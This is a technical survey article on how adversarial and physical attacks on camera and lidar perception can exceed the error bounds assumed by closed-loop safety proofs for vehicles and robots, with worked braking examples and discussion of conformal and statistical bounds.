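# Adversarial and Physical Attacks on Perception Error Bounds in Safety Proofs

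## Perception error bounds and the attacker

A perception error bound, written γ, is the largest perception error that a safety proof for a vehicle or robot allows. Such a proof might show that a car never hits the car in front, or that a taxiing aircraft never leaves the runway, provided that the vehicle's estimate of distance or position is never off by more than γ. Engineers usually set γ by running the system in ordinary conditions and recording how far its estimates differ from the true values. This method is sensible for ordinary errors, but less clearly so when an attacker causes errors deliberately. For more than a decade, security researchers have shown how to cause such errors with altered images, printed patterns and false signals aimed at sensors.

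### The pipeline and the closed loop

Self-driving cars, wheeled robots and drones mostly share one layout, which Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, set out in a survey of attacks on their sensors. Sensors produce raw data. A perception module, nowadays mostly neural networks, turns the data into an estimate of the state of the world, such as the distance to an obstacle. A controller turns the estimate into steering, throttle and brake commands, and the vehicle moves. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, write one turn of this cycle as four equations:

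- Sensing: oₜ = g(sₜ, eₜ)
- Perception: ŝₜ = h(oₜ)
- Control: uₜ = π(ŝₜ)
- Dynamics: sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, uₜ)

Here s is the true state at time t, and e is everything else that affects the sensor data, such as light, weather or the colour of the car ahead. The sensor output o is a camera image or a laser scan, ŝ is the estimate of s, and u is the command. The perception error is the difference between ŝ and s. Engineers write the controller π and get f from the physics of the vehicle. The functions g and h are harder to work with, because nobody has a usable formula for g, which describes how a street turns into an image, and h is a network with perhaps millions of parameters.

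The last equation feeds the first, forming a closed loop in which perception guides control, control moves the vehicle, and the movement changes what the sensors record next. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) uses the example of a cruise control system in which one network estimates the distance to the car ahead and another estimates the offset from the middle of the lane. If the true gap is 30 metres and the module reports 40, the controller does not brake, the gap shrinks, and the next image comes from a position the vehicle would not have reached with a correct estimate. Errors can build up this way, or their effect can disappear if the next few estimates are good.

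A camera records light as a grid of brightness and colour values. An ordinary single camera doesn't measure distances, so a network has to infer them from apparent size, position and context. A lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so an echo after 200 nanoseconds means a surface is 30 metres away (the pulse travels there and back), and a timing error of ten nanoseconds shifts the measured distance by 1.5 metres. Many such measurements make a point cloud, a three-dimensional map of the surroundings. Radar measures range with radio waves, less finely than lidar but in almost any weather.

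Manufacturers combine these sensors in very different ways. According to Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, Tesla uses 8 to 11 exterior cameras and no lidar, while Waymo's sixth-generation robotaxi has 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars. The choice of sensors affects security as well as cost. Gupta and Passerone rate the skill needed to interfere with a camera as low, since a printed pattern in its line of sight can be enough, and the skill needed for a lidar as medium, since the attacker must calibrate a laser.

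### Why proofs do not start from the image

The most direct proof would show, for example, that the module reports five metres for every image the camera could produce when a car is five metres ahead. This requires a precise definition of that set of images. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak) uses this example and concludes that there is no known way to write such a definition. The image depends on the distance, the make of the car, the weather and whatever else is on the road. *CAMUS* (Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues, 2019) had already given the lack of such a definition as the reason formal verification of perception had hardly begun.

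Definitions in words do not help much. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) gives the example of defining a pedestrian as something with legs, a torso, arms and a head. Checking this definition against an array of pixels requires a definition of a leg, which is no easier to write than a definition of a pedestrian.

Two approaches partly address this problem. Cai and colleagues train a second network to generate images from states, then prove safety for every image the generator can produce. They acknowledge that safety with the generator does not guarantee safety on a real road. *Abstract Rendering* (2025) gets closer to real geometry. For a scene stored digitally as a cloud of soft coloured blobs, its method computes a set that contains every image obtainable from a continuous range of camera positions. This gives "every image" a mathematical meaning for that scene,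 but only as the scene was modelled, so it does not cover a sticker that someone later puts on a road sign.

So most verifiers leave the image out. The standard move is in Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*. They let an image z arise from the true state x through an unknown function q, and they make no attempt to write q down. They look at what comes out of the perception map p instead:

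p(z) = Cx + e, with ‖e‖ ≤ γ

The matrix C selects the part of the state that the camera is meant to measure, such as position but not velocity, and e is the perception error. The bound means that the estimate is within γ of the true value. Dean and colleagues call the camera and network together a virtual sensor, which measures position imperfectly, and control theorists have long worked with imperfect sensors. Miao and colleagues note that reasonable error bounds make many existing tools for proving stability and safety available, but learned perception modules come without such bounds. A perception contract refines this bound by replacing the single number γ with a set of permitted outputs for each true state.

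The drawback is that γ enters the proof as an assumption. In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) say that an assumption connects what is proved about a model to what should hold for the real machine. If the assumption fails, nobody should trust the guarantee. They collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers on control, verification and run-time assurance. Sensing and perception accounted for only 8.5 per cent of the labels they assigned, against 53.8 per cent for assumptions about the mathematical model. Security made up 1 per cent of the guarantees, but the sample deliberately excluded the security literature.

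Safety guarantees in recent work are still conditional. *VISION-SLS* (2026) offers a hard guarantee if the upper bound on the perception error is valid. It reports 100 per cent safety on a small-scale autonomous driving benchmark, where an earlier method reached 93 per cent.

Dean and colleagues assume no particular distribution for the error in these proofs. The error may take the most harmful value within γ at every step, which they call an adversarial noise model. The proof therefore already covers an attacker who can only cause errors smaller than γ, however he times them. To defeat the proof through perception, he has to push the error past γ.

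### Noise, unfamiliar conditions and opponents

Errors have several origins, and a bound measured in ordinary operation does not stand in the same relation to all of them.

Random noise is the easiest disturbance to handle. Grain in a dark image or jitter in a lidar's timing is unrelated to the weak points of the network that processes the data, and it occurs so often that ordinary test runs contain plenty of it. Dean and colleagues note that many computer vision algorithms tolerate random pixel noise well, and it is reasonable to expect a bound on the error for such disturbances.

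Unfamiliar conditions make perception errors worse. In Miao and colleagues' simulations, rain and fog enlarge the errors of the cruise control system, and in one scene the network does not detect the vehicle ahead at all. Miao and colleagues added a run-time correction built from recorded perception errors, which restored safety in 33 of 45 simulated scenarios where the system had violated it. They suggest that the remaining failures may come from places where their description of the module's errors did not match its behavior. Peper and colleagues make the more general point that a change of environment at deployment can break the assumptions under which a system passed verification. Still, engineers can collect data in fog, whereas an attacker can search for the image on which a network does worst.

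Unlike random noise, an attacker searches for a change that causes an error. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) measures the difference this makes for classifiers, networks that assign a label to an image. It compares the smallest change of any kind that alters the label with the smallest change that does so in a randomly chosen direction. If the boundary between two labels is close to flat, the random change has to be about √d times larger, where d is the number of values in the input. This is because a random direction in a space of many dimensions is almost at right angles to the shortest path to the boundary, so only about 1/√d of each random step brings the image closer. For a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, d is 10,000 and the factor is 100.

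Fawzi and colleagues show that even an attacker restricted to a random one per cent of the input dimensions needs a change only about ten times as large as an unrestricted attacker would need, which may still be too small to notice. Their estimates fitted the deep networks they tested. The result concerns changes in labels, so it cannot be converted into metres of perception error. It does explain how a network can pass extensive random testing even when a harmful input lies very close to the test images.

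*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) shows that if a classifier makes any mistakes on noisy images, harmful inputs near the clean ones follow naturally. A low error rate under noise is therefore weaker evidence of robustness to attack than it looks. To be robust in one of the senses the paper studies, a classifier must have an error rate of practically zero under heavy noise.

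### Adversarial examples and threat models

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a model give a wrong output while staying close to the original by some measure. The US standards agency NIST (2025) dates early instances of such attacks to 1988 and, for spam filters, to 2004. In 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to compute such inputs for neural networks. The attacker keeps the network's parameters fixed and adjusts the image a little at a time to increase the network's error, whereas training adjusts the parameters a little at a time to reduce it.

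How dangerous this is depends on what the attacker can do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) defines a threat model as a set of assumptions about the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Without a threat model, a claim of robustness tends to be either untestable or trivially false, since anyone can defeat a camera by covering the lens. For the same reason, *Physical AI* (2026) warns against comparing attack success rates across threat models.

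Much of the theory describes the attacker's capability with a single number, the perturbation limit ε, which is the most the attacker may change each pixel or measurement. This limit applies to the perception module's input, while γ limits the error in its output, and a small input change can cause an error well above γ. Physical attacks often need a different description. A printed patch may change the pixels it covers by any amount, but it covers only part of the image and has to work from many distances and angles.

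The attacker's knowledge is the other main variable. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the target model, including its architecture and training data, and can compute which change does the most damage. Few real attackers know this much, but according to NIST, researchers study the case mainly to test a system against the worst adversary it could face. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals but may be able to submit inputs and observe the outputs. Keeping the model secret gives limited protection. NIST reports that recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to fool a classifier. An attacker can also build a substitute model, develop an attack using full knowledge of it, and use the same attack on the real target, where it often works too.

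In *GUARDIAN*, Rober, Rose and How (2026) show how an attack on perception can affect a closed-loop system. Their simulated aircraft taxis at five metres per second, and a network estimates its position and heading ten times a second from runway images of 8 by 16 pixels. The aircraft is safe as long as it stays within ten metres of the centreline. They assume a bound on the network's error, which engineers can determine by calibration after training. Earlier verification had shown that, in nominal conditions, this network and its simple steering rule keep the aircraft on the runway from most starting positions. Rober and colleagues let a white-box attacker alter each pixel by at most ε = 0.021, about two per cent of the range if pixel values run from 0 to 1. In the run they present, the unprotected aircraft leaves the runway.

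The earlier verification was correct, but it covered only nominal images, and the attacker supplied different ones. A proof that relies on the error bound γ is vulnerable in the same way. If engineers measured γ in ordinary operation, an attacker may be able to exceed it. The proof would then no longer show that the vehicle is safe, though it would not show that the vehicle will crash either. How much protection remains depends on how large an error an attacker can cause and how the vehicle responds to it.

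## How a closed-loop safety proof uses the error bound

When a vehicle steers by camera, its perception error and its position affect each other, and any safety proof has to account for this. The error depends on where the vehicle is, because a network usually does best in places that resemble its training images, and the error in turn affects where the vehicle goes. Dean and colleagues treat the camera and network as a virtual sensor. Their proof uses one inequality for each dependence and combines the two to get γ.

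### Staying near the training data

The first inequality concerns perception. At each training point engineers know the true position, so they can measure the error p(z) − Cx there. Call the largest of these errors R₀. Dean and colleagues assume that the error changes gradually as the vehicle moves away from a training point: within some radius r, each metre of distance adds at most S to it. At a distance d from the training data, therefore,

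‖e‖ ≤ R₀ + S·d

The second inequality concerns motion. Dean and colleagues consider linear systems, in which the next state is a weighted sum of the current state, the command and any outside disturbance. The perception error enters such a system as noise added to a measurement, and engineers can calculate how strongly the closed loop amplifies it. Let Φ be the largest deviation that any sequence of errors of size one can produce, and let D be the vehicle's distance from the training data when perception is perfect. Then

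d ≤ D + Φ·‖e‖

Substituting the second inequality into the first gives the bound:

‖e‖ ≤ (R₀ + S·D) / (1 − S·Φ) = γ

(The published theorem has D where this substitution gives S·D.) The result requires S·Φ to be less than 1 and the vehicle to stay within the radius r. If R₀ is 0.5 metres, S is 0.2, D is 1 metre and Φ is 2, then γ is about 1.2 metres and the vehicle stays within about 3.3 metres of the training data. If Φ were 5, S·Φ would equal 1 and there would be no finite bound, because each metre of error would move the vehicle far enough to add another metre of error.

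Designers therefore look for a controller with a small Φ, one that does not react strongly to errors, and accept that it will follow the planned path less closely. The condition on Φ is needed in at least some cases. Dean and colleagues construct examples in which a controller that breaks it becomes unstable under an error that changes no faster than S allows.

Tests of the method in CARLA, a driving simulator, used a network trained on about 30,000 images. Controllers designed with the condition kept the vehicle near the training data, while standard controllers designed without it drove the vehicle away from the data until perception and control failed together. The tests included no attacker, so ordinary errors can be enough to start this failure.

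Engineers estimate S by sampling many positions around each training point, taking the steepest change in error they observe, and adding a margin. Every sample pairs a position with the image that the scene normally produces there. A sticker on a road sign changes that pairing, so R₀ and S no longer describe how the network behaves. The error can be far above R₀ even when the car is at a training position, so staying close to the training data does not protect against this kind of attack.

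### A margin in every command

Most vehicles have nonlinear dynamics. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Dean, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) handles a broader class of systems than linear ones by building a margin for perception error into each command.

A control barrier function h assigns a number to every state. The number is positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. For a car approaching an obstacle, h could be the remaining distance minus the distance the car needs to stop. The controller must choose commands that satisfy

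rate of change of h ≥ −α(h)

where α is zero when h is zero and increases with h. The car may use up its margin quickly while the margin is large, but only slowly as it nears the edge, and at the edge h may not fall at all. A car that starts in the safe set and obeys this rule stays there. In practice a filter takes the command from an ordinary controller and makes the smallest change that satisfies the rule.

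The rule depends on the true state, which the controller does not know. The measurement-robust version uses the estimate x̂ and subtracts the most harm that an error of size γ could do:

(rate of change of h, computed at x̂) − γ·(L₁ + L₂‖u‖) ≥ −α(h(x̂))

The constants L₁ and L₂ limit how fast the terms of the rule can change as the state changes. If x̂ is within γ of the true state, a command that satisfies the stricter inequality at x̂ also satisfies the original one at the true state. The ‖u‖ term increases the margin for strong commands, because a hard turn based on a wrong position can do more harm than a gentle one.

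A large γ can make the inequality impossible to satisfy. For each state, Dean and colleagues derive an error level below which a suitable command must exist. They also show how many training images each region needs to keep the error below that level, assuming the error shrinks in a particular way as nearby data increases. Working controllers often include a slack term that lets the filter violate the inequality slightly when no command satisfies it, so they may not enforce the safety condition.

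The tests used a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that has to balance. In one test, a kernel regression model estimated the Segway's position and pitch by comparing each new camera image with its 800 training images, and the filter assumed γ = 0.2. With a standard filter, the Segway left the safe set, although the largest error in that run was only 0.183. With the measurement-robust filter, it stayed inside. The largest error in the second run was 0.201, slightly above the assumed bound, so the theorem did not strictly cover that run. The Segway stayed safe presumably because the proof allows for a worse combination of errors than the one that occurred.

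### Searching for the worst sequence of errors

The barrier method gives a rule for choosing commands. Reachability analysis finds the states from which a finished controller could fail. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) applies this analysis to vehicles with imperfect perception, in a framework named RoVer-CoRe.

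The proof treats the perception error as an opponent's move. The estimated state is x̂ = x + e, where x is the true state and e is the error. The opponent knows x and may choose any e within the bound at every instant. The computation starts from the failure states, such as all positions off the runway, and works backwards in time, finding at each step the error that brings the vehicle closest to failure. The result is the set of all starting states from which some sequence of permitted errors leads to failure within the time limit. From any other starting state, the vehicle is safe for that period as long as the error stays within the bound.

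One of Lin and colleagues' case studies is a taxiing aircraft with the same speed and runway limits as the simulated aircraft that Rober and colleagues drove off the runway by altering pixels. In both cases, a simple formula turns a network's estimates of position and heading into a steering command. Lin and colleagues computed bounds wide enough to contain a chosen share of the network's errors on a test set of simulated runway images. They could prove that an aircraft starting on the centreline would stay safe for 20 seconds with bounds that contained up to 99.68 per cent of the test errors. With bounds that contained 99.7 per cent, the original controller was unsafe, but other settings of the same steering formula were still safe.

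The proof therefore leaves out about one test image in 300. If operation resembled the test set, an error of that size would occur about every half minute on average at ten images a second. One such error would probably do little harm, since the analysis assumes that errors are always as harmful as possible. But the theorem doesn't cover it, and an attacker would look for such images and try to produce many in a row.

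A second case study shows why random testing is a poor substitute for this search. A rover drives among obstacles in the dark, and its position error may grow by 0.1 metres per second along each axis until it turns on its headlights. For each starting state on a grid, Lin and colleagues simulated 10,000 trajectories with random errors. The simulations missed many unsafe states that the backward computation found. More simulations would probably not have helped much, because the estimates had settled after the first 1,000.

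Lin and colleagues write that perception can be modelled as the true state plus a bounded error without loss of generality, because engineers can always choose a bound large enough to contain every error that occurs in use. They add that this makes the analysis more conservative. Under attack, it may become too conservative, since a bound that also covers an undetected obstacle would prevent the car from driving normally.

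### From the safety requirement back to perception

Sayan Mitra's group at the University of Illinois starts from the safety requirement and calculates which perception outputs the vehicle can tolerate, instead of measuring γ first and then checking whether the vehicle is safe. Hsieh, Li and colleagues take this approach in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*.

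The main example from Hsieh and colleagues is a car that has to stay in its lane. A network estimates the car's distance from the lane centre and its heading relative to the lane. They divide the possible states into regions and use recorded data to learn the network's typical output in each one, including any systematic bias. A program then analyses the controller's code to find the outputs that would make the car unsafe. The method draws the largest set around the typical output that contains none of these. The result is an approximate abstraction of perception, a simple stand-in for the camera and network that gives a set of possible outputs for each true state. It has the form of a perception contract, which says that if the network's output always falls inside the set, the car stays in its lane.

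Hsieh and colleagues could not prove that the real network satisfies the contract, because such a proof was well beyond the verification techniques available to them. Instead, they measured how often it does, using simulator images with varied lighting and road surfaces. In some regions, the network's output fell inside the permitted set more than 90 per cent of the time. Agreement was sometimes low in very safe states, such as when the car was in the middle of the lane and pointing straight ahead.

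A figure of 90 per cent is far from a guarantee, and it applies only to the kinds of images in the sample. The permitted sets do not have this weakness, because they depend on the controller, the vehicle's motion and the network's typical output. An attack that makes the network break the contract does not change what the car can tolerate. A security analyst can therefore use the sets to see how far an attacker would have to push the reading at each position before the safety argument failed.

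All of these methods account for the worst errors within the permitted range. In all the tests, the evidence about real perception came from recorded or simulated data. Engineers need statistics to judge what such data can establish, whether they use simple sampling or a method such as conformal prediction.

### A braking car

A car drives at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. It travels 10 metres during its 0.5-second reaction time, then brakes at 6 m/s². Braking from speed v at deceleration a takes v²/(2a) metres, which here is 400/12, or about 33.3, so the car needs about 43.3 metres in total to stop.

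Suppose engineers set γ to 2 metres. The controller starts to brake when the estimated distance falls to 45.3 metres. If the estimate is too high by the full 2 metres, the true distance is 43.3 metres and the car stops just as it reaches the obstacle. If the estimate is too high by less than 2 metres, or is too low, the car stops short of the obstacle. This is a complete safety proof for errors of up to 2 metres.

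Now an attacker makes the perception module report 15 metres too much. The estimate reaches 45.3 metres when the obstacle is really 30.3 metres away. The car uses 10 metres to react and has 20.3 left for braking. Its speed at the obstacle follows from the usual formula for constant braking:

impact speed² = 20² − 2 × 6 × 20.3 ≈ 156

That is an impact at about 12.5 m/s, or 45 km/h.

The same calculation works for any overestimate e. The car is short of stopping distance by e − γ metres, and its impact speed is the speed it would have lost over those metres:

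impact speed = √(2a(e − γ))

The formula applies when e is larger than γ, and the result cannot exceed the initial speed. With these numbers, the result reaches that limit when e exceeds γ by 33.3 metres, because the car then hits the obstacle before it starts to brake.

| Error beyond γ | Impact speed |
|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 1.1 m/s (4 km/h) |
| 1 m | 3.5 m/s (12 km/h) |
| 5 m | 7.7 m/s (28 km/h) |
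| 13 m | 12.5 m/s (45 km/h) |
| 33.3 m or more | 20 m/s (72 km/h) |

The impact speed grows with the square root of the excess error, so it rises steeply just beyond γ. An error one metre above γ causes a collision at 3.5 m/s. Each further metre adds less speed, and the attacker needs four times the excess error to double the impact speed.

The duration of the error matters too. At 20 m/s the car covers the 2-metre margin in a tenth of a second. If the false reading begins just as the car should brake and ends within that time, the next correct estimate triggers the brakes and the car still stops in time. For the 15-metre error to have its full effect, the attacker must maintain it for 0.75 seconds.

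If engineers set γ to 15 metres instead, the car would begin to brake at an estimated 58.3 metres, and this attack would fail. But the car would stop 15 metres short of every obstacle when the estimate was correct, and an attacker who could cause a larger error would still succeed. No practical γ covers a hiding attack, in which the module reports no obstacle.

The theorem in this example is "if the error never exceeds γ, the car does not hit the obstacle". It stays true under attack, but it no longer applies once the error exceeds γ. The car may then crash, as it does with an error of +15 metres. An error of −15 metres also breaks the assumption, but the car brakes too early and stops 17 metres short, so it does not hit the obstacle. A driver behind might still not react in time.

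The safety guarantee can resume after a brief violation of the error bound, because the barrier proof applies from any starting point inside the safe set. If the car is still inside the set when the attack stops, the theorem covers it again from that moment, as long as the error stays below γ. An attacker therefore has to keep the error large for long enough to move the car out of the set, or at least to a point from which ordinary errors can push it out.

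### Guaranteed-safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) make a much broader proposal with the same conditional structure in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They argue that safety-critical AI systems should come with quantitative guarantees, and that testing alone cannot provide them, partly because an adversary may be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs.

The design has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or bounds the probability that it fails to. In the braking example, the world model consists of the equations of motion and the assumption that the error is at most γ. The specification is that the car doesn't hit the obstacle, and the short calculation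 serves as the verifier.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. Level 0 has no world model. At level 4, the model is a proven simplification of the laws of physics. Level 5 also has no world model, because the specification has to hold in every possible world. They suggest designers might treat sensors at level 5 and accept weaker models for things like social behaviour.

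A bound that holds in all circumstances might be achievable for a sensor's electronics, but not for perception error, because someone could put a patch on the road sign. A claim about the perception error bound γ therefore always needs some assumption about the scene.

The proposal also includes "provably compliant" sensors, which would come with a physics-based proof that they meet their specification and a protocol that reveals tampering. Such a sensor would help against someone who opens the camera or replaces its data. It would not help against a printed patch, because the camera still records the scene correctly and the error arises in the network that processes the recording.

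Their example of a self-driving car is closer to the present problem. Its world model covers the car's other components, nearby road users, the weather and human behaviour. It doesn't list a threat model, although their example of translating computer code does. The car also has run-time monitors, which check whether the world model's assumptions still hold, and a backup system that takes over when those assumptions fail. The backup relies on weaker assumptions and guarantees only a more basic level of safety. It has to bring the car to a safe state, because switching off a moving car's controller would be dangerous.

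Dalrymple and colleagues also explain how uncertainty about a world model affects the safety guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most p in each step, a system that is safe according to the model is safe in reality for n steps with probability at least (1 − p)ⁿ. With ten steps a second and p at one in a million, that is about 96 per cent for an hour of driving. This calculation is reasonable for rare accidental errors, but an attacker who holds a false reading in place makes the model wrong at every step for as long as the attack lasts. A small p measured in ordinary traffic is therefore weak evidence of safety during an attack.

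The same problem affects the remark about redundant sensors. If two detectors each fail at most once in n cases and their failures are independent, both fail together at most once in n² cases. An attacker who targets both at once removes that independence.

### The dispute over proofs about the physical world

Critics have questioned whether such proofs can establish much about physical systems. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that a proof applies only to a simplified and uncertain representation of the world. In its example, engineers formally verified the onboard software of the Perseverance Mars lander, but the guarantee did not cover the landing, or even a computer failure caused by a defective transistor.

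Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, makes a related objection in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He argues that a world model moves the problem without solving it, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality closely enough. He would rather people spent that time on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking why it would or would not be a problem.

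Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, answers these objections in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She accepts that the guarantees are about a model, but argues that the model only has to be a sound over-approximation rather than exact, meaning that it allows for everything that can really happen and possibly more. For example, a model that only limits the temperature to below 50 degrees can be correct without predicting the temperature. She adds that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that this one at least makes them explicit. If the model turns out to be wrong, a run-time monitor can detect the mismatch and switch to a more cautious controller.

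Agustín Martínez Suñé objects in a comment on Dickson's post that the proposal does not depend on a failure rate of zero, since a specification can contain probabilities. Steve Omohundro, another co-author of the proposal, argues in the same discussion that nobody needs to verify arbitrary systems, because engineers can design new ones to be provably safe.

In a comment on Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds called it "risible" to claim that useful sound over-approximations are feasible. He thought run-time monitoring was an excellent idea, but "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee".

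That last objection is too strong for conditional guarantees. The braking proof is valid, and a monitor would check whether the error is still below γ, which the proof cannot do. The practical difficulty is that the monitor needs an independent way to tell that the distance estimate is wrong. In the example, it also has to raise the alarm before the true distance falls below 43.3 metres, which happens a tenth of a second after the car should have started to brake.

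The work on closed-loop control supports part of each side's case. The assumption that the error is at most γ is a sound over-approximation in Ammann's sense if it is true. The taxiing proof by Lin and colleagues shows that engineers can use such an assumption to draw useful conclusions about a physical system, at least in simulation. But Lin and colleagues took the bound from test images, and neither their proof nor Ammann's argument shows that it would hold against an attacker, which is where Dickson's and Hatfield-Dodds's doubts apply. Omohundro expects AI to make formal proofs much faster and cheaper to produce, which would help with the verifier's part of the work but provide no evidence about γ.

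Omohundro comes close to conceding this in his comment on Ammann's reply, where he writes that security proofs need a model of the adversary. If an attacker can only use a system's digital channels, proofs about the software are enough. Physical attacks require models of the device and proofs against a defined class of attackers, which he says goes beyond today's common practice. For a car, that would mean replacing a γ measured in ordinary traffic with one that holds for every patch, laser or light source in the threat model.

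## What a statistically estimated bound covers

Engineers who measure γ in ordinary traffic see only a sample of the errors their perception module can make. The largest error in the sample is a risky choice for γ, since the next drive may produce a larger one. Statistical methods can put an upper bound on how often that happens if the next drive resembles the drives in the sample.

### Counting trials

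Suppose engineers set γ to 2 metres, as in the braking example, and then complete 3,000 independent test drives on which the error never exceeds 2 metres. Let p be the probability that the error exceeds 2 metres at some point on a drive. The probability of 3,000 drives without such an error is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. This is about 5 per cent if p is 0.1 per cent, and smaller if p is higher. The engineers can therefore claim with 95 per cent confidence that p is at most about 0.1 per cent.

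As a rule of thumb, N trials without a failure support an upper limit of about 3/N on the probability of failure. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) gives a more general form, in which the probability of success after k failures in N trials follows a beta distribution with parameters N − k and k + 1. One failure in 3,000 drives raises the limit from 0.1 to about 0.16 per cent.

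A failure limit of 0.1 per cent per drive is a modest guarantee for a fleet, because it allows ten failures a day if the fleet makes 10,000 daily drives. Showing that the failure rate is below one in a million takes three million drives without a failure.

The trials must also be independent, and successive camera images are not. At ten images a second, 3,000 images cover five minutes on one road in one kind of weather, so researchers often treat a whole drive as one trial and record only its largest error.

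Hsieh and colleagues calculated which perception outputs a lane-keeping car can tolerate, and used a different formula, Hoeffding's inequality, to estimate how often a real network stays within those limits. They collected at least 300 simulated images for each region of the state space. With 300 images, the inequality gives a margin of √(ln 10 / 600), or about 0.062, at 90 per cent confidence, whatever the observed rate. If 95 per cent of the images in a region met the limits, the true share is at least about 89 per cent at that confidence level. They warn against reading this figure as the probability that the car is safe, because conditions on a real road may be distributed differently from those in their simulator.

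### Conformal prediction

Counting trials starts with a value of γ and estimates how often it fails. Conformal prediction works in the opposite direction: engineers choose an acceptable failure rate δ, and the data determine γ. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, describe the common "split" version, which uses one set of data to train the network and a fresh set to calibrate the bound. Engineers record n errors on the fresh data, sort them by size, and set

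γ = the ⌈(1 − δ)(n + 1)⌉-th smallest recorded error

where the brackets mean rounding up. The guarantee is that

P(next error ≤ γ) ≥ 1 − δ

With 99 recorded drives and δ = 5 per cent, the formula gives 0.95 × 100 = 95, so γ is the 95th smallest of the 99 errors. The next drive adds a 100th error. If that error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 100, it has a 95 per cent chance of being among the 95 smallest, in which case it is no larger than γ.

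The argument assumes only exchangeability, meaning that every order of the n + 1 errors is equally likely. Independent drives under the same conditions satisfy this assumption. The method is attractive for perception because the errors can have any distribution and the network can be of any kind.

A lower chosen failure rate δ requires more recorded drives. A bound with δ = 5 per cent needs at least 19, and one with δ = 0.1 per cent needs at least 999. With fewer drives, the rank given by the formula is beyond the end of the list, so γ is infinite.

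The guarantee also has little safety margin. If no two errors are equal, the probability that γ holds is at most 1/(n + 1) above the target, so a 95 per cent bound from a large data set fails on about one drive in twenty. The 95 per cent is an average over all the data sets that engineers might have collected, so an unlucky set can produce a γ that fails more often.

### Conformal bounds in a closed loop

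*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) combines such bounds with reachability analysis. One of its test systems is a simulated one-tenth-scale racing car that has to take a corner between walls. A network and a filter turn 21 lidar distances into an estimate of how far the car is from its planned path and heading.

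The errors are largest near the corner, so a single γ for the whole track would be needlessly large elsewhere. Geng and colleagues divide the track into regions, each with its own conformal bound, and split the total failure rate of 5 per cent among them, so the probability that any bound fails is at most 5 per cent. A reachability program then computes every position the car could reach with errors inside these bounds.

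They simulated 4,000 runs of five seconds each, using 1,000 to choose the regions, another 1,000 to calculate the bounds and the remaining 2,000 as a test. With nine regions, they verified that the car stays at least 20.95 centimetres from the walls, and the bounds held on 97.5 per cent of the test runs. The verification took 212.5 hours. An existing method that sets a bound for each moment in time, instead of each region, gave at most 19.99 centimetres.

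In the other test system, a network estimates the position of an underpowered car on a hill from a picture of the scene. Geng and colleagues trained the network on pictures with different levels of contrast and then blurred the pictures in all 4,000 runs. The regional bounds still held on 94.7 to 96.1 per cent of the test runs, because the calibration runs contained the same blur.

Suganda and Hu (2026) put conformal bounds into a control barrier function in *Formation-Aware Adaptive Conformalized Perception for Safe Leader–Follower Multi-Robot Systems*. In their simulation, one wheeled robot follows another around an oval track and must keep the leader in its camera's view. Errors grow towards the edge of the view, where they also do the most harm. They used 450 calibration runs to set bounds for three zones, with permitted failure rates of 1 per cent near the edge, 10 per cent in the intermediate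 zone and 45 per cent near the centre.

| Safety margin | Successful runs out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 4 |
| One bound from the low-risk zone | 23 |
| One bound from the high-risk zone | 73 |
| Separate bounds for the three zones | 95 |

The bound from the high-risk zone did worse than the separate bounds because it was often so large that no command satisfied the safety condition.

The three failure rates add up to 56 per cent, so the proof guarantees only a 44 per cent probability of safety, much lower than the 95 successes suggest. Suganda and Hu attribute the gap partly to the calculation, which treats every error beyond its bound as a loss of safety, although most such errors near the centre of the view are harmless. An attacker has no reason to cause harmless errors, so the 51 successes beyond the guaranteed 44 are weak evidence about a robot under attack.

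Both guarantees apply to fixed distributions, and neither study included an attacker. For Geng and colleagues, the 95 per cent is a probability over starting positions and sequences of perception errors. Suganda and Hu assume that calibration and operation have the same controller, sensors, class of environment and distribution of starting states.

### How the controller changes the conditions

This assumption can fail even when nobody interferes. Building the bound into the controller changes where the vehicle goes, so its perception errors can differ from the ones engineers used to calculate the bound.

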